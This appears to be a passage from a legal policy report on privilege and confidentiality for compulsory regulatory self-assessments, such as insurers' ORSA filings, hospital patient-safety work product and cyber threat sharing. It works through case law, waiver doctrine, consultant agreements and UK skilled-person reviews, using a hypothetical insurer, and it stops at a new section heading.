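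Material that meets the definition gets stronger protection than an ORSA report. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 299b–22*, the privilege covers the hospital's own copy and applies against regulators as well as plaintiffs. Nobody may use the material in an administrative or disciplinary proceeding against the provider. A criminal court can obtain it only after a judge has read it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses work product that identifies a provider or patient risks a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act. The ORSA model act has fines for insurers that file late but no penalty for leaks.

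The ORSA laws thus protect almost any material, but only when certain parties hold it. The patient-safety statute protects a narrower class of material no matter who holds it, so protection depends much more on how the statute defines that class. Courts have disagreed about that definition.

The best-known dispute began when Jean Charles sued Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville for malpractice and asked for its records of adverse incidents, which Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see. The hospital handed over some documents but withheld others, mainly "occurrence reports", which Horty Springer's *Southern Baptist Hosp. of Fla., Inc. v. Charles* describes as reports of events that depart from the hospital's routine or could injure someone. The hospital stored these reports in its patient-safety system and claimed they were work product. According to Midpage, the trial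 court ordered the hospital to produce them, an appeal court sided with the hospital in 2015, and the Florida Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2017.

The Florida court reasoned that the reports were not work product because Florida law required hospitals to create and keep them and the state constitution gave patients access to them, according to the hospital's request for US Supreme Court review (Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, 2017). Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017) adds that a hospital cannot shield records from patients simply by choosing where to put them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 October 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

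Both sides had a reasonable argument from the text. The federal definition excludes information that exists separately from the safety system, and the hospital could argue that these reports existed nowhere else. But Congress also wrote that the Act does not limit a provider's duty to keep records under state law. The patient's argument is more convincing, because on the hospital's reading the same legally required report would be privileged only if the hospital kept no second copy outside the protected system.

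Kentucky's highest court had already ruled similarly in *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, refusing to protect an incident report that the University of Kentucky Hospital had created through its own safety system. GrayRobinson's *Hospital Incident Report Not Patient Safety Work Product* explains that the judges cited state regulations requiring hospitals to keep such reports in the regular course of business.

*Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an article by Parks on the American Medical Association's website, warned that exposing such information in malpractice cases can stifle sharing. The association represents doctors, who are often the defendants in those cases. The warning is plausible, but the Florida and Kentucky rulings concern reports that hospitals had to write anyway. The reports are more likely to get worse, because a hospital that is unsure which ones the Act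 covers may list what happened and leave out why. The Act partly remedies this by letting anyone analyse the same incident again outside the protected system. A hospital can keep a bare record for the state and do its frank analysis for the patient safety organisation, though it then has to do some of the work twice.

The hospital model might not protect compulsory self-assessments. An ORSA report is a record that state law requires, so if a legislature copied the patient-safety definition into an ORSA law, a court that followed the Florida reasoning could hold that the report was not protected. To avoid this, the drafter would have to name the required document as protected and exclude the ordinary records it is based on.

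### Whether the regulator may act on what it reads

An insurance commissioner can use an ORSA report against the insurer that wrote it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 takes nearly the opposite approach. It encourages companies to share signs of cyberattacks, such as an internet address that an attacker used, with the federal government and with each other. The Act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and restricts how regulators can use it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. A bank that reports malicious code on its servers therefore has less reason to fear a case over the poor security that let the code in.

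A regulator's freedom to act has a price in candour, and the earlier formula can include it. Let u be the chance that the commissioner acts against the firm because of the record, and E the cost of that action to the firm. The firm then writes the weakness down only if

G > p × L + u × E

In Gulfside's flood example, the repair was worth $4 million, and a privilege covering every copy cut the expected cost of lawsuits to $1.2 million. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the commissioner reads about the gap and orders Gulfside to hold more capital, which would cost the company $20 million. That adds $4 million to the expected cost. The total of $5.2 million is more than the repair is worth, so Gulfside describes its storm model vaguely. With a ban on regulatory use, the expected cost falls back to $1.2 million and Gulfside describes the gap plainly, but the commissioner who reads about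 it cannot order the company to hold more capital.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who has to act on the information. Other companies can block an attacker's address as soon as they learn it, so restricting enforcement against the company that reported it does the public fairly little harm. Only the commissioner can make Gulfside hold more capital, so an ORSA report that the commissioner could not act on would be close to useless, however frank it was.

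A drafter who bans regulatory use of a report must also decide whether the regulator may follow up on what it reads there, even if it may not quote it. If the commissioner reads about the flood gap and then sends examiners, who find it in the model, Gulfside will argue that they knew where to look only because of the report. A ban that covered such leads could leave the commissioner worse off than if the report had never arrived, because every later case would begin with an argument about where the evidence came from.

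A legislature could also let the commissioner use the report to order repairs or more capital, but not to fine the insurer for what it admits there. This would help most where a weakness is also an offence. It would not help Gulfside in the example, because Gulfside fears the capital order itself. Insurers will be somewhat less candid if the regulator can act on what they report, though inspections can partly make up for this.

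The 2015 Act also shows that a promise with an expiry date can lapse. Congress passed the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Lawmakers revived it on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and the president signed a renewal on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). A stopgap spending bill in September 2026 moved the next expiry to 11 December. The Act was still in force on 23 November, 18 days before that deadline, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

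The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment on government pressure over online speech.

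These lapses are a rough test of whether the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and his members had been sharing for years. The protection lapsed for only about seven weeks in total, so his experience doesn't show that companies would keep sharing if it disappeared for good.

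During the first lapse, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill to make the liability protections retroactive, so that companies that kept sharing would still be covered. Insurers don't face that uncertainty, because the ORSA confidentiality section has no expiry date. A policyholder may sue years after a report is written, so protection that could expire before then would do little to reassure an insurer deciding what to include.

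## Keeping legal privilege after disclosure to a regulator

The ORSA laws protect the commissioner's copy of a report but not the insurer's own. To keep its copy out of court, an insurer could claim attorney-client privilege or work-product protection, but a routine risk assessment usually qualifies for neither. Even when a document qualifies, showing it to a regulator can destroy the protection.

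### Why a routine assessment is rarely privileged

Attorney-client privilege covers only confidential exchanges about legal advice, so hiring a lawyer to write a document isn't enough. In 1975 the board of Diversified Industries hired a law firm to find out whether employees had kept a slush fund for bribing customers' purchasing agents. In *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1977), a panel of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the firm's report was not privileged because the lawyers had investigated facts and made business recommendations, which non-lawyers could have done just as well. The full court reversed that ruling the following year and treated the report as privileged. A company can therefore claim the privilege for some internal investigations, but it has to show that it wanted legal advice.

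Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The author need not be a lawyer. Documents that a company prepares in the regular course of business do not qualify, even if a lawsuit is already likely. The protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege because an opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing that it substantially needs them and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Judges protect a lawyer's opinions and legal theories much more strongly.

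An ORSA report fails both tests. Gulfside's risk staff don't write it to get a lawyer's advice, and they would have to write it every year even if nobody threatened to sue. If Gulfside's lawyer sent the board a confidential memo advising it on the company's legal exposure from the flood gap in the storm model, the memo would be privileged, but the fact that the model has the gap would not be.

### Experts who work for the firm's lawyer

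Lawyers often need technical help before they can give advice. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an accountant at a tax law firm had refused to tell a grand jury what a client had said to him. A federal appeals court in New York compared him to an interpreter. The court said that a client who needs an accountant to make complicated accounts intelligible to the lawyer keeps the privilege, just as a client who needs a translator does, but that there is no privilege if the client wants the accountant's own advice.

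Under the Kovel rule, a storm modeller's explanation of the flood gap could be privileged if Gulfside's lawyer hired the modeller to help the lawyer advise on whether Gulfside had misled its investors, but Gulfside's annual model review would not become privileged just because the lawyer signed the modeller's contract.

Capital One claimed work-product protection for an expert's report and lost for a similar reason. The bank had retained the cybersecurity firm Mandiant since 2015. After a 2019 data breach that affected roughly 100 million US residents, the bank's outside lawyers hired Mandiant under a new agreement. According to Hutnik (2020), in *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*, the lawyers asked for the same analysis that the 2015 contract described. The law firm Willkie (2020) adds that the bank did not relabel the cost as a legal expense until December 2019.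 About fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm received the report.

Customers suing Capital One over a data breach also asked for Mandiant's forensic report. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Litigation was likely when Mandiant did the work, but the court concluded that the bank would have obtained the report in the same form even without the prospect of a lawsuit, as ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action* explains.

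The ruling suggests that routing ordinary safety work through lawyers may not make it privileged. An expert hired by the lawyers needs a different task from the ordinary safety work, as well as a different contract. A bank could commission one report for the engineers who repair its systems and another for the lawyers who defend it, but only the second would have a good claim to protection.

### Selective waiver

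Ordinarily, a firm that voluntarily discloses a privileged document to an outsider, such as a regulator, waives the privilege against everyone. Selective waiver is the doctrine that the firm may show the document to a regulator and keep the privilege against everyone else.

The doctrine began with the full court's 1978 decision in the Diversified case. The company had given its lawyers' report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under subpoena, and a customer suing the company wanted it too. The court held that Diversified had waived the privilege only with respect to the SEC. It explained its reasoning in a single paragraph. Companies had begun hiring independent lawyers to investigate their own misconduct, and the judges feared that a broader waiver would discourage this practice.

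Judge Danny Boggs made a fuller case for selective waiver in a 2002 dissent. He argued that without it, a company will usually refuse to show the government its privileged papers, so neither the government nor private plaintiffs will see them. Allowing selective waiver, he reasoned, lets the government learn more and leaves the plaintiffs no worse off.

Most courts hold that a company that gives privileged documents to a regulator can no longer withhold them from other parties. The leading case is the Tenth Circuit's *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006). Qwest, a telephone company under federal investigation, gave the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of protected documents and held back another 390,000. Both agencies promised in writing to keep the documents confidential, except where the law or their own duties called for disclosure. Investors who were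 suing Qwest asked for the 220,000 pages, and the court let them have everything except passages containing the lawyers' opinions.

The court mainly objected that selective waiver does not serve the purpose of the privilege, which is to encourage clients to speak frankly to their lawyers. Selective waiver encourages companies to speak to the government, which may be desirable but is a different goal. It might make employees more guarded with the company's lawyers, because the company could pass on what they said to the government at less risk to itself. Earlier courts had also thought it unfair to let a company choose which of its opponents could read a document.

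The judges also doubted that companies needed the protection, because Qwest had handed over its documents knowing that investors were already suing and that nearly every appeals court had rejected selective waiver. The court asked the Justice Department for its views, but the department took no position.

This is the least convincing part of the decision. A dispute over waiver reaches a court only after a company has disclosed something, so judges never see cases where companies disclosed nothing. Qwest itself withheld more than it disclosed, and nobody knows how much of the rest it would have handed over with firmer protection. The objection about purpose is stronger, but it concerns judges extending an existing privilege, and a legislature is free to pursue a different goal.

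Qwest's confidentiality agreements did not help it either. The Justice Department used some of the documents in a criminal trial and produced some in three criminal proceedings. The department did not have to file them under seal or record where they went. The court did not decide how it would rule if an agreement barred further disclosure without the company's consent.

The Ninth Circuit was less receptive to confidentiality agreements in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012). Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and film producer, was in business with the heirs of Superman's creators. A former employee took documents from his files and sent them to D.C. Comics, which later sued him. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the employee, and they subpoenaed the documents at his request. The prosecutors promised not to give the documents to private parties unless the law or a court required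 it. D.C. Comics then demanded everything Toberoff had given the prosecutors, and the court ruled that the company could have it.

The judges reasoned that an agreement signed after a client has received legal advice can't have encouraged the client to be frank when asking for it. That reasoning applies well to a one-off letter from a prosecutor, but less well to a standing rule, which clients would know about before they spoke to their lawyers.

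By 2012, ten federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, had rejected the selective waiver doctrine, and only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials*, 2012). State courts in Georgia and California have refused to apply it even where the company had a confidentiality agreement. The Supreme Court declined to review the Qwest decision (McGrath and Cross, *The Supreme Court Declines to Review Qwest on "Selective Waiver"*, 2006).

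Congress has not adopted a general rule of selective waiver either. It rejected an SEC proposal for one in 1984. In 2006, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules voted to publish a draft Rule 502 that included selective waiver. When Congress approved Rule 502 in 2008, it said that the rule gave courts no basis for letting parties agree to selective waiver.

### Whether a compulsory filing waives privilege

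An insurer might argue that it never waived the privilege because the law forced it to file. Involuntary disclosure does not automatically waive the privilege, but courts define "involuntary" narrowly. In Toberoff's case, the Ninth Circuit held that a subpoena without a threat of punishment for contempt did not make disclosure involuntary. Toberoff had asked for the subpoena and had not blacked out privileged passages, although it allowed him to.

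The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lost a similar argument about papers it had given to a Defense Department audit agency. According to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*, a federal appeals court held that MIT's disclosure was voluntary, even if MIT made the choice when it became a defence contractor and accepted a duty to disclose. An insurer's opponent could argue that the insurer also chose to enter a regulated business. That would stretch the MIT ruling, because an insurer's duties are imposed by statute rather than agreed to by contract.

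The insurer's argument is weaker on what the ORSA law requires. Gulfside must report its capital forecast, but the Vermont text doesn't require it to attach its lawyer's memo. If it attaches the memo anyway, a judge could easily find that it did so voluntarily.

### Preserving a privilege and creating one

Legislatures can remove this uncertainty with a non-waiver clause. Congress enacted one for banks in 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x). A bank that gives information to its regulators in the supervisory process can still claim any privilege it had against everyone else. A related section lets federal agencies share privileged information with one another without waiving the privilege. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that these provisions spare banks from choosing between making mandatory disclosures and keeping their privilege.

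The bank statute protects submissions only to the authorities it names. An earlier version covered federal banking agencies, state bank supervisors and foreign banking authorities, but not the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* describes how the bureau had to argue that it had the same authority as the older agencies. The current text, quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, names the bureau. A drafter should describe recipients broadly enough to include regulators created later.

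ORSA laws contain a similar clause. Under Vermont's version, an insurer does not waive "any applicable privilege or claim of confidentiality" by disclosing material to the commissioner, or when the commissioner shares that material as the law allows. Many state legislatures thus let insurers keep privilege over material in these filings, although most judges do not allow this for disclosures to regulators in general.

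The word "applicable" limits the clause to documents that were already privileged. Capital One's report had no work-product protection, so a non-waiver clause covering all four regulators who received it would have made no difference. Vermont separately declares that filed material is "confidential by law and privileged", which creates a privilege, but only for copies held by the department, the NAIC or a consultant.

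Suppose Gulfside files its storm assessment along with its lawyer's memo. In a state court, each clause on its own would have these effects:

| Document | Non-waiver clause only | Clause declaring filings privileged only |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's memo, Gulfside's copy | Still privileged | Privilege may be lost |
| Lawyer's memo, commissioner's copy | Still privileged | Privileged |
| Storm assessment, Gulfside's copy | Not privileged | Not privileged |
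| Storm assessment, commissioner's copy | Not privileged | Privileged |

A statute needs both clauses because each protects a copy that the other does not. Even with both, Gulfside's own copy of the storm assessment is open to discovery.

### The attempt to create a privilege for self-criticism

Judges once seemed likely to fill that gap. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case over a patient's death, a federal judge in Washington refused to make the hospital disclose minutes of meetings where staff had reviewed their own work. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticising care frankly if plaintiffs could read the minutes, and that patients would suffer as a result. Lawyers began to call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege, and companies claimed it for their internal reviews.

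The Supreme Court weakened the idea in 1990, when it refused to recognise a privilege for the peer reviews universities use to decide whom to promote. It said judges should be especially reluctant to create a privilege where Congress had considered the competing concerns and not provided one.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of safety meetings held on his ship before his accident. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews, because companies have good reasons to conduct them anyway, including a wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits. In the terms of the candour calculation, the judges assumed that G, the gain from finding and fixing a weakness, is usually larger than the expected cost of the record. That may be true when a company decides whether to hold a meeting,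 but it is less obviously true when the company decides how much to write down.

The ruling weakens any claim to this privilege for an ORSA report, because the report is a routine review that an insurer completes before anything has gone wrong. An insurer also has a weaker argument than the cruise line that the reviews would stop without the privilege, because state law requires them.

Judges have also disagreed about whether pilots' reports under the Aviation Safety Action Program are privileged. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, families of the victims sought reports from the airline's programme. In 1997 a federal court in Florida declined to apply the self-critical analysis privilege but recognised a separate, qualified privilege for the reports. It accepted that disclosure could discourage pilots from reporting. After a Comair jet crashed on take-off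 at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal court there refused to recognise such a privilege. It noted that Congress had limited the Federal Aviation Administration's disclosure of voluntarily submitted safety information but had not created a privilege in civil lawsuits.

The Florida court was more persuasive on why pilots report, and the Kentucky court on who should decide. Neither trial court's ruling binds other courts, and the Supreme Court once described an uncertain privilege as "little better than no privilege at all". A pilot filling in a report cannot know where the next crash will lead to a lawsuit, so even a favourable ruling offers limited reassurance.

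Some state legislatures have created the privilege by statute. The Tenth Circuit listed Illinois, Kansas, North Dakota and Oregon as states that protect insurers' reviews of their own legal compliance, and several others that protect environmental audits. These laws can cover a company's own copy, but they are state laws, not federal ones.

### State privileges in federal court

Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence determines which privileges apply in federal court. If a claim arises under state law, the judge applies the state's privileges. If it arises under federal law, the judge applies federal privileges, which come from the Constitution, federal statutes and rules, and federal court decisions. State legislatures can't create federal privileges. When the same evidence bears on both federal and state claims, most federal appeals courts apply federal privilege law to both.

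Suppose Gulfside's state goes further than the ORSA model act and makes every copy of an ORSA report privileged, including the insurer's own. Gulfside's latest report contains its forecast of a $200 million shortfall after two severe hurricanes in one season. Meanwhile, Gulfside has told its shareholders that it could comfortably withstand such a season. The hurricanes come, and two groups sue:

1. Policyholders with unpaid claims sue in state court for breach of contract. They ask Gulfside for the report. The judge has to apply the state statute and refuses their request.
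2. Shareholders sue in federal court under federal securities law, alleging that Gulfside misled them. They ask for the same report. The state privilege does not bind the judge, who finds no federal equivalent and sees that the forecast is highly relevant. Gulfside has to produce it, probably under an order limiting who may read it.

Whether the state privilege applies depends more on whether the claim arises under state or federal law than on which court hears it. If a policyholder from another state brought the contract claim in federal court, the privilege would normally still apply.

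A state's non-waiver clause has the same weakness. If Gulfside had filed its lawyer's memo with the commissioner, the federal judge in the shareholders' case would apply federal waiver law and might well find that Gulfside had given up its privilege, leaving it worse off than if it had not filed the memo.

Gulfside could ask the court to recognise a new privilege. Federal judges can do this "in the light of reason and experience", and in 1996 the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapists and their patients, partly because every state already had one. Gulfside could point to widespread state protection for ORSA filings, though those laws generally don't protect the insurer's own copy. It could also invoke the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law that limits how far general federal statutes can override state insurance regulation, but it would have to persuade the judge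 that a rule about evidence counts as regulation of insurance.

The federal gap also changes the candour calculation. In the earlier example, a privilege covering every copy cut the expected cost of Gulfside's flood memo from $6 million to $1.2 million, and fixing the model was worth $4 million. Let f be the share of the original $6 million that comes from federal claims, which a state privilege does not affect. The expected cost in millions of dollars is then

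6f + 1.2(1 − f) = 1.2 + 4.8f

This is below $4 million only if f is less than about 58%. A company would write the memo if it mainly fears contract claims, but not if it mainly fears federal securities claims.

### Choices for a drafter

Congress can provide the most complete protection. A federal statute can create a privilege, prevent waiver, or do both. It binds state and federal courts and can also cover the firm's own copy. The bank statute only preserves existing privileges. Congress has usually been willing to legislate for a particular kind of regulator or information rather than for government investigations in general, so a narrow proposal probably has a better chance of passing.

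A state legislature can control its own courts and agencies, and federal courts usually apply the state's privileges to state-law claims. It cannot protect a report against federal claims, and a court in another state may apply its own privilege law. A state statute is still worth having if most of the likely plaintiffs are customers suing over contracts or injuries. The state should tell firms that the statute does not cover federal claims, so that they do not file legal advice believing it will stay privileged everywhere.

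A confidentiality agreement can require the regulator, and anyone else who signs, to file the document under seal, record every use, and get the firm's consent before disclosing it further. Those terms would give a firm a better argument against waiver than Qwest had, particularly for work product, because some appeals courts have left open the possibility that such an agreement could preserve protection. But a private agreement cannot create a privilege or stop a court from ordering disclosure, and in the Ninth Circuit it will not preserve attorney-client privilege. A regulator may also be unable to accept strict terms, because they could require it to get the firm's permission before using the document against the firm.

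A firm can separate legal advice from factual assessment without new legislation. The risk staff write what could go wrong, how likely it is and what it would cost. The lawyers write about liability in a separate document, which the firm does not file. This keeps the advice privileged in both state and federal courts, provided the firm also restricts who reads it internally. Separating the documents does not protect the factual assessment.

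Separation also lets the firm move awkward facts into the lawyers' document and file a bland assessment. Gulfside could describe its storm model to the commissioner in general terms and discuss the flood gap only with counsel. A drafter can make that harder by requiring the filed assessment to list every material weakness the firm knows about, including any that its lawyers or their experts found first. The firm would have to disclose the weakness but not the legal advice about it.

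## Sharing with outside consultants: ownership, control and consent

A commissioner who receives a frank report still has to judge it. Gulfside's forecast depends on a storm model, and an insurance department may employ nobody who can tell whether the model is sound. A few reports a year don't justify a permanent storm modeller, so the commissioner hires one as a consultant when needed.

That modeller's other clients may include Gulfside's rivals, or Gulfside itself. Suppose the commissioner hires Breakwater, an invented consultancy. If Breakwater hopes to work for Gulfside later, it may review the model too leniently. If it already works for a competitor, it may use what it learns to help that competitor set prices on the same stretch of coast. Even if it does neither, it may store the report on a poorly secured laptop.

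US bank regulators worry about security even on their own systems. In July, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2026) and two other agencies announced that examiners would use enhanced procedures for highly sensitive material, such as reading it at the bank instead of copying it to agency computers. The agencies also promised to tell a bank about any material breach of supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them.

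An insurer that distrusts the consultant will write less in its self-assessment. In the earlier candour calculation, with only the commissioner's copy protected, a damaging record had an 8% chance of costing Gulfside $60 million, an expected cost of $4.8 million. Gulfside still recorded the weakness because repairing it was worth $5 million. If the risk of a leak from Breakwater raises that chance to 8.5%, the expected cost rises to $5.1 million and Gulfside leaves the weakness out.

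### What the ORSA agreement must contain

The NAIC model act requires a written agreement between the commissioner and any consultant who receives ORSA information. The agreement sets out who controls the data and how the consultant must look after it, deals with subpoenas, and bans permanent databases. Vermont Statutes Online's *Confidentiality* has the same terms.

The agreement must specify procedures for keeping the information confidential and secure. The law sets no minimum standard for them, so a basic precaution such as keeping the files locked up would arguably be enough. The consultant must tell the insurer if someone subpoenas the data, but the law does not expressly require it to tell anyone if a hacker steals them. A commissioner can add that requirement to the agreement, and the bank regulators' 72 hours is a sensible deadline to copy.

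The consultant must also agree in writing to maintain the material's confidentiality and privileged status, and verify in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the material confidential. The second requirement suits another regulator, which can cite an exemption in its public-records law. It is odd for a private company, because a contractual promise cannot override a court order. Breakwater can best meet it by citing the ORSA law, which protects consultants' copies. If Breakwater keeps its files in another state, the commissioner's lawyers should check whether courts there would respect that protection.

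The commissioner keeps ownership of the shared information, directs how the consultant uses it, and remains solely responsible for enforcing the law. Breakwater may advise that Gulfside needs another $100 million of capital, but only the commissioner can order Gulfside to raise it.

An agreement with a consultant must also provide for the insurer's written consent. An agreement with the NAIC need not.

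### What "ownership" means here

The ownership term determines whether the commissioner or the consultant controls the data. The commissioner owns the report, so Breakwater may store it but needs the commissioner's permission to do anything else with it.

Gulfside keeps its rights in the original. The term covers only information that the commissioner shares with the NAIC or a consultant. Other parts of the law also protect the insurer's interest in the material, since the commissioner needs the insurer's consent to publish it and the insurer keeps any privilege it had before filing. Gulfside can keep using its storm model, license it to another company, or show its forecast to a lender without asking the commissioner.

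The law is less clear about what the consultant produces. Breakwater might build a spreadsheet that reruns Gulfside's hurricane scenarios with different assumptions. The commissioner never shared the spreadsheet itself, only data that it contains. If the agreement doesn't mention such work, Breakwater could claim to own the spreadsheet and adapt it for its next client. The agreement should either give the commissioner ownership of the consultant's workings or apply the same use limit to anything that would reveal the insurer's data.

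Nobody can own what a modeller remembers, so someone who has learned that Gulfside ignores flood damage along one stretch of coast will still know it when working for a rival. The commissioner could ban the people who did the review from working for Gulfside's competitors for a year or two. That would raise the fee and deter some bidders, which may be a serious drawback in a field as small as storm modelling.

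### Bank ratings as the regulator's property

US bank regulators claim much more, treating some information as their own property. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, confidential supervisory information "remains the property of the Board" even when it is in the bank's own files. With certain exceptions, a bank may not disclose it without written permission from the Board's general counsel.

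Supervisors rate banks under a system called CAMELS, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In 2013, Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* warned that a bank needed its regulator's written consent to share even its own rating with a potential buyer, an insurer covering its directors against lawsuits, or most consultants.

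The Federal Reserve's current rule is looser. A bank may show supervisory information to a service provider that needs it, if the provider agrees in writing to follow the Federal Reserve's restrictions and use the information only for the contracted work. The bank must keep a written record of these disclosures and produce it on request. The ORSA agreement does not require such a record, though one would help a commissioner trace a leak.

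Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a document that a bank prepares for its own business is not confidential supervisory information while the bank holds it, even though the Federal Reserve's copy is. The exception does not cover any part that would reveal the supervisors' views. A bank can therefore show its loan forecasts to an investor, but it has to remove any paragraph that quotes the examiner's opinion of them.

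If a drafter copied the property language into a self-assessment law without this exception, Gulfside could need the regulator's permission to show its own forecast to a reinsurer. The regulator has a reasonable claim to control a rating that its examiners wrote, but its claim to control every copy of a firm's self-assessment is much weaker.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, currently treats its non-public information, including ratings and examination reports, as its property wherever it is held. In August it proposed to claim ownership only of information in its own possession. It argued that the existing rules give too much weight to confidentiality, obstruct legitimate business such as merger talks, and make it harder for the public to hold the agency to account. It also thought that a reference to criminal penalties had made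 banks reluctant even to ask for permission.

The OCC would still restrict what banks may disclose, because it accepts the usual arguments that confidentiality encourages candour and helps prevent bank runs. The comment period closed on 5 October 2026.

The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) contains a similar proposal. Banks typically need the FDIC's approval before they disclose its confidential information. Under the proposal, a bank with a business reason could share it without approval with its lawyers, qualifying service providers and certain potential merger partners, as long as each recipient signed a confidentiality agreement.

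Insurance drafters could borrow the third-party beneficiary clause from these agreements. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), each agreement would have to make the regulator an intended third-party beneficiary, so that the regulator could sue to enforce a contract between the bank and the recipient. In an ORSA case, the commissioner and Breakwater make the contract, but Gulfside suffers most if Breakwater misuses the data. The model act does not give Gulfside a right to enforce the contract. The contract itself could give Gulfside that right, but only for misuse of the data, so that Gulfside could not use it to punish Breakwater for unwelcome advice.

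### Checking the consultant for conflicts

The ORSA model act does not require the commissioner to check a consultant for conflicts of interest, but state laws on a related filing, the Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure, do. In that filing, an insurer describes how its board and managers run the company. Delaware Code's *NAIC and third-party consultants* (2025) requires any consultant who helps review it to verify to the commissioner, with notice to the insurer, that the consultant has no conflict and has internal procedures for monitoring conflicts and protecting confidential material. Rhode Island's version, which Counsel Stack's *NAIC and third-party consultants* reproduces, is almost identical.

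Notice gives the insurer a chance to correct the consultant. For example, Breakwater may see no conflict in a contract with one of Gulfside's rivals because it ended last month, but Gulfside may have heard that the rival is about to renew it. The check is still weak, because the consultant judges its own conflicts and the section does not define a conflict. A commissioner would learn more if the consultant had to list its insurance clients from the past three years and report any new ones during the review.

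The same Delaware section lets the commissioner hire lawyers, actuaries, accountants and other experts at the insurer's expense. They work under the commissioner's direction and control, in a purely advisory role. Because the insurer pays, a small department can afford good advice, but the commissioner has less reason to keep the work short.

### Skilled-person reviews in the United Kingdom

British regulators publish figures on a similar arrangement. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them commission a review of a firm by an outside expert (a "skilled person" in the Act). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses this power, and so does the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA commissions reviews when it wants more information, expert advice, or assurance on a particular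 subject.

The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the expert. Usually the firm proposes someone, the FCA approves the choice, and the firm signs the contract. Alternatively, the FCA hires the expert itself, after assessing technical ability, resources, conflicts of interest and commercial factors. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays. The report goes to the FCA in either case.

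Firms do most of the hiring. The table includes the latest quarter for each regulator. The PRA's figures come from its *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*.

| Regulator and period | Reviews commissioned | Firm hired the expert | Regulator hired the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2025/26 | 31 | 26 | 5 |
| FCA, April to June 2026 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| PRA, 2024/25 | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| PRA, 2025/26 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
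| PRA, March to May 2026 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The FCA's 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. The three in insurance, two of insurers and one of an intermediary, were much cheaper, at about £625,000 altogether, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 averaged about £2.9 million.

The PRA reports lower figures. It estimates that the 14 reviews it commissioned in 2025/26 will cost £7.0 million, an average of £500,000 each, compared with £22.2 million for 28 reviews the year before. These are estimates for new reviews, while the FCA reports the cost of finished ones, so the two regulators' averages are not strictly comparable. Before 2025/26, the FCA instead reported the cost of all reviews in progress.

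An expert chosen by the firm has a commercial reason to please it, because the firm may offer more work later. The regulator limits this problem by controlling the scope of the review and keeping the power to reject the firm's choice. An AI developer that chooses its own outside evaluator creates much the same incentive. If the regulator selects the expert, the expert may want to please the regulator instead, and finding more problems can generate more paid work. The market is small enough for both incentives to matter, since 11 consultancies carried out the FCA's 31 reviews.

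A British firm can propose an expert, but it cannot prevent the review by withholding consent. An American insurer may be able to keep an outside consultant from seeing its ORSA report.

### The insurer's consent

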